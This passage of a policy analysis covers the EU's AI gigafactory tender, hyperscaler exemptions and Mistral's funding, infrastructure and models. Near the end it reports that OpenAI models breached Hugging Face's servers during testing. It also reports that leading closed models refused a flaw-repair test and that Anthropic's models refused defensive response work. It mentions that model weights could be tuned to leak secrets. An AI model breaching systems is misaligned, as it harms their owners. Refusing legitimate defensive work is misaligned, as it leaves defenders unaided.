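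The tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers and to keep control of the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it. Those services may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC presents the exemption as a way to create an open commercial market. It also solves a practical problem, because American companies remain subject to American law however they design their services.

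Even under the exemption, the operator must screen the hyperscaler's end users and prevent data from leaking through the shared infrastructure. But a hospital that bought an AI service from an American hyperscaler inside a gigafactory would have little more protection from the CLOUD Act than it has today, even though the machines would be in Europe and a European company would run the building.

In March 2026, before the tender opened, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers held a dominant or controlling position. The rule on coordinators partly meets this demand, since a hyperscaler cannot lead a bid. The rules are less clear about a hyperscaler that rents most of a site. The test of control covers commercial ties, so a coordinator that depended on a single American customer for its income might fail it.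 However, the exemption for anchor customers does not limit the share of capacity they can take.

In September 2026 Open Future argued that the companies with enough demand to make the gigafactories profitable probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also argued that by building so far ahead of European demand, the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need very large computing sites, and is pushing European AI towards methods that use them.

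The official answer is to build in stages. Large customers help to pay for the first stage, and bidders must present a plan with deadlines for attracting more European users afterwards. BTW Media, a trade site, adds that public buyers can observe demand and performance before they pay for the expansion. This approach deals well with the risk of building sites that nobody uses, but it is less convincing on dependence, because a hyperscaler may want a long lease and the promised European customers may never come. EuroHPC has some leverage, since the second stage also depends on whether the consortium has met its contractual targets. How much this helps will depend on whether those targets include a wider customer base.

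### Who would use the computing

There is less evidence of demand for the gigafactories than of interest in building them. The early proposals came from would-be builders. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform mentions the Commission's aim of tripling EU data centre capacity within five to seven years, but that is a target for supply. Stan wrote that the gigafactories would together more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. European users would have to use all of that added capacity within a few years, or much of it would go to foreign customers.

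Training new models is unlikely to fill the sites. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family Meta released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of H100 time to train. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could supply that in about 13 days, and all seven sites at their final minimum size could supply it about 170 times a year. This is a rough calculation, and today's leading developers use far more computing, much of it for experiments before the final training run. But only a handful of European companies train models at close to this scale.

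Inference, the everyday use of finished models, looks like a bigger source of demand, and it grows with each bank, factory or ministry that adopts AI. EuroHPC seems to expect this, since it plans to use 40–50% of its initial computing time for services such as ready-made models, which suit public administrations and smaller companies.

This weakens the case for very large sites, though, because companies can spread everyday use, unlike a large training run, across many smaller data centres, including those that hyperscalers already run in Europe. CEPS's *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals* (2025) raises a similar doubt, asking whether Europe should copy the American approach on a smaller scale or invest in alternative kinds of AI. It also finds that the EU's AI factories are mostly being built outside the leading centres of AI expertise, and without making use of Europe's most favourable energy conditions.

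According to press reports in 2025, Oracle planned to install about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for OpenAI at a single site in Abilene, Texas, as part of the Stargate project. EuroHPC's table counts each GB200 as 3.44 H100s, which would give Abilene almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the final minimum for all seven gigafactories combined.

Winning bids may well exceed the minimum, because EuroHPC awards extra points for size up to 100,000 H100-equivalents at a medium-sized site and 200,000 at a large one. If every winner built to those limits, the seven sites would have a million in total, still fewer than Abilene. The gap in electricity is narrower. After expansion, the gigafactories together should have at least 930 megawatts for computing equipment, while the plan for Abilene was about 1,200 megawatts for the whole site. With the newest chips, 930 megawatts could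 run well over 600,000 H100-equivalents. Europe's capacity would still be split among seven sites, which matters little for everyday use but a great deal to a developer that wants to train one very large model.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could bring in some of the missing European customers, because ministries, hospitals and armed forces would need European suppliers for their most sensitive contracts. A gigafactory under an EU-controlled coordinator would be well placed to compete for those contracts. At present, a consortium that spends money on protection from foreign law has to hope that customers will pay extra for it, whereas the Act would require some public buyers to do so.

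A preference for European suppliers would have a limited effect, since most private companies could keep using American services. It also would not end the dependence on American chips, because a European cloud company can meet an ownership test while running everything on Nvidia processors.

The Act is also late for the first round of gigafactories. The Commission proposed it in June 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year for a law of this size. Consortia bidding for the sites had to prepare their business plans without knowing which contracts the final law would reserve for European suppliers. Banks will give more weight to a signed lease with a hyperscaler than to customers that a future law might create. If consortia sign long leases now, they may have less capacity left for European public bodies once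 the Act takes effect.

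## Mistral as a European champion

A gigafactory would give Europe processors, but someone still has to develop the models that run on them, and many European politicians hope that Mistral will. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Mistral is now the leading candidate to be a European champion in AI, meaning a company that governments favour so that Europe has at least one global competitor in an industry. The usual precedent is Airbus, which European governments supported with loans for decades until it could match Boeing.

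The argument for favouring one company starts with the scale of the investment. An AI developer has to pay for most of its computing before it knows whether anyone will buy the result. Mensch has put the price of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. If governments spread their money and orders over a dozen start-ups, perhaps none could afford to build a competitive model. The weakness is that governments have to pick the company before they know which one will succeed.

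Foreign governments would also find it harder to cut off access to a European developer's models. An American order like the one Anthropic obeyed in June 2026 would not directly bind a French company. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, made this point to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, saying that politics had already affected access to AI. Europeans can keep any open-weight model they have downloaded, including a Chinese one, so Mistral's contribution is to supply new versions under European law.

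Supporters also hope that a champion will keep skilled people in Europe. Mistral's three founders all left American employers to start it, but that is not much evidence of a wider effect. Mistral's *European AI*, a set of policy proposals, calls for a fast-track EU visa for AI researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, and for incentives to keep talent. Both measures would also benefit Mistral's rivals, so governments could adopt them without favouring one company.

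Critics worry that a government with a champion will write rules to suit it. Customers who switch from an American supplier to Mistral may also still depend on one company, which can raise its prices or stop publishing its weights. Public favour can also take business from other European developers. In *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, Mealha mentions Germany's Aleph Alpha, which works for governments and regulated industries, the defence company Helsing, and Switzerland's Apertus, whose models and training data are fully open. Each is smaller than Mistral, and a ministry that chooses Mistral by default may never find out whether one of them would have served it better.

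### Support from France and the EU

President Emmanuel Macron has personally promoted Mistral. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, he urged television viewers to download Le Chat, the company's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT. That June he appeared at a Paris technology fair with Mensch and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and praised their plans for French data centres.

The French state is both a shareholder in Mistral and a customer. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the company and took part again in the latest funding round. On 16 December 2025 the armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. The agreement gives the forces and affiliated public bodies access to Mistral's tools, under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency. Luxembourg also formed a partnership with Mistral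 in June 2025, covering defence and public administration, and later invested in the company.

The EU's support is newer and less direct. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which it calls the largest equity round by any European technology company. Samsung led the round, and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads. EQT, a private investment firm, manages the fund, so the fund's investment is weaker evidence of political favour than a military contract or a president's advertisement.

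### The dispute over the AI Act

The fear that a champion will shape the rules has some precedent. In autumn 2023, EU negotiators settling the final text of the AI Act wanted it to cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of detailed legal obligations. Fortune (2024) reported that Mistral also pushed back. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, argued publicly against strict rules.

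Mensch replied to critics that Mistral did not oppose regulation. He wanted the law to cover the products in which AI can do harm, and expected the makers of those products to demand safe models from developers. This is a serious position, although it would have left companies like his with few legal duties. The final law nevertheless put obligations on general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, and gave freely licensed open models some exemptions.

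In February 2024, the month member states approved the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not release. ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* reports that Mistral would get access to Microsoft's supercomputers and Microsoft would sell Mistral's models to customers worldwide. The timing embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as an open and independent European alternative. Still, the episode is limited evidence of regulatory capture, because Germany and Italy took the same side as France with less at stake in Mistral, and the three governments did not get what they asked for.

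### Models, data centres and advance orders

Mistral has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Most of them run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The company also trains custom models on a client's own data and sells access to models on its servers. Customers who use the servers can choose to have their data processed in Europe, although some of it may still go to subcontractors elsewhere.

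The licence terms for Mistral Large 4, its newest model, protect this business. Anyone can download, modify and use the model commercially, but *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) notes that a company offering it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. A hospital can therefore run Large 4 on its own machines indefinitely, but a European cloud company that wants to run it for a hundred hospitals must first reach an agreement with Mistral. Open weights thus reduce dependence on Mistral without ending it.

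Mistral is also becoming a computing company. Lacroix, its technology chief, said that processors were getting scarcer and that Mistral was building data centres to secure capacity for itself and its customers, VentureBeat reported. The first site, south of Paris, has 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and a capacity of 44 megawatts, and Mistral borrowed $830 million for it. At EuroHPC's conversion rate for the slightly older GB200, the site has the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s, nearly twice as many as JUPITER and more than a large gigafactory needs when it opens.

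Mistral is building a second site in Sweden. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) puts the investment at €1.2 billion and calls it Mistral's first such project outside France. The company aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*, and for 1 gigawatt by 2030. The 2030 target is slightly more than the combined minimum for all seven expanded gigafactories, although the EU's figure covers only the computing equipment. Mensch estimates that a gigawatt would cost about twice Mistral's valuation. Mealha puts Mistral's current spending on data centres at €4 billion.

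In August 2026 Mistral introduced European Compute Units, which commit customers to several years of spending in return for access to computing capacity that Mistral will build. Lacroix said the commitments last around five years with no early exit. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, much as a gigafactory consortium can show its public purchase contract. Unlike EuroHPC, buyers of the units bear the risk that the capacity arrives late, as The Next Web points out.

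The first buyers were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the IT services group Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. These are large, experienced buyers, and their willingness to commit for five years is some evidence of demand. But ASML is also a major investor in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, so their orders are weaker evidence than orders from independent buyers would be. Mistral has not published the capacity, prices or delivery dates, so outsiders cannot currently tell whether the five have ordered a large or very small part of the planned gigawatt.

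### Foreign owners and partners

Mistral's shareholders come from three continents. ASML led the company's €1.7 billion round in September 2025, and Samsung led the next one. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Nvidia, BlackRock and American venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, alongside European investors such as BNP Paribas and Eurazeo. Microsoft is also a shareholder but did not join the September 2026 round.

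The announcement does not give the size of each holding. If all €3 billion went on new shares, more than twenty investors split about a seventh of the company, so none of them can have gained control through that round, and a minority shareholder cannot switch off Mistral's models. Foreign ownership would matter more if Mistral's investors wanted to sell the company to an American buyer. French law lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI, which gives France some protection as long as the government is willing to use that power.

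Mistral's July 2026 deal with Microsoft is a harder test of its independence. Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, and Mistral is installing thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors to supply it. Neither company disclosed the exact sum or the amount of computing. Microsoft also began offering two Mistral models to its own customers, and it took no new stake. Mistral needed Microsoft's supercomputers in 2024, so selling capacity to Microsoft is progress. But an American hyperscaler will use part of the capacity that Mistral promotes as European, a compromise that the gigafactory tender also allows.

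Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in a joint interview with Mensch that combining American and European technology could provide "continuous and assured access" (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). Mensch said the two companies were closing Europe's gap in infrastructure. According to the joint press release by Microsoft and Mistral (2026), customers can run Mistral's models in Microsoft's cloud or on their own machines, either connected to that cloud or with no outside connection.

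How well Smith's argument holds depends on which of these a customer chooses. A power company that runs an open-weight model on disconnected machines could keep working through an American cut-off, although it would stop getting Microsoft's updates. A company that uses the same model in Microsoft's cloud, which is usually easier, cannot count on this because Microsoft is subject to American orders. Customers can also rent capacity in Mistral's French data centres through Microsoft. A European company then operates the machines, but Microsoft may still control the customer's account.

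Mistral also has partners outside the United States. In August 2026 it said it would host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. Customers' data goes to Mistral's servers, and Z.ai released the weights without restrictions on their use. This fits Mistral's definition of sovereignty, which concerns control over where and how a model runs. But it is in some tension with the company's own sales argument. In October Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese open models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. He warned that somebody could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets, and that China might restrict exports. Hosting GLM-5.2 in France does not by itself remove the risk of leaks, since any hidden behaviour would be in the weights.

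The company is also seeking partners in the Gulf. In August, Mistral (2026) announced a partnership with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. It has discussed a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates.

### How its models and finances compare

Large 4 is Mistral's best model by a wide margin. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Those processors equal roughly half of JUPITER's capacity at EuroHPC's rate for the GB200. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October.

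*Mistral*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives Large 4 a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of professional work, coding and science. By Maier's count, Large 4 ranked tenth of the 23 models in one comparison on that index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late October. Mistral Medium 3.5, which Microsoft began selling in July as part of the partnership, scores 5.

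The preview scored 38 on the previous version of the index, already behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Its score fell to 25 after Artificial Analysis changed the index so that 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) adds that twelve models with open or soon-to-be-open weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5's score did not change. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the new scores are probably the better guide. They suggest that open models in general, not only Mistral's, are further behind than they seemed.

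The gap is smaller in programming. Large 4 scores 48% on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, about the same as Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, and uses 47% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the harder coding tests, it scores 41%, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Mistral also reports the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw. Several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result partly measures whether a model will attempt it. For people defending a network, that can matter as much as skill. When OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing in July, Anthropic's models refused much of the response work, and Hugging Face's team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

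Mistral called Large 4 the best open model built in the West, but that claim may already be out of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. A European company that only wants a strong model whose weights it can keep can now choose an American one as well as several Chinese ones.

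Mistral is still far smaller financially than Anthropic and OpenAI. It is valued at €21 billion (about $24 billion), while Anthropic is valued at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, roughly 40 and 35 times as much. Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, which is less than Anthropic pays xAI each month.

Mistral has so much less to spend that it has good reason to sell control instead of trying to have the best model. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* described Mistral as clearly behind in the race for the best models but said it might still find its own market. Stock says customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask for business continuity above all. Bergqvist reports particular growth outside Europe, in Asia and North America, where Mistral cannot count on European governments to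 send it customers.
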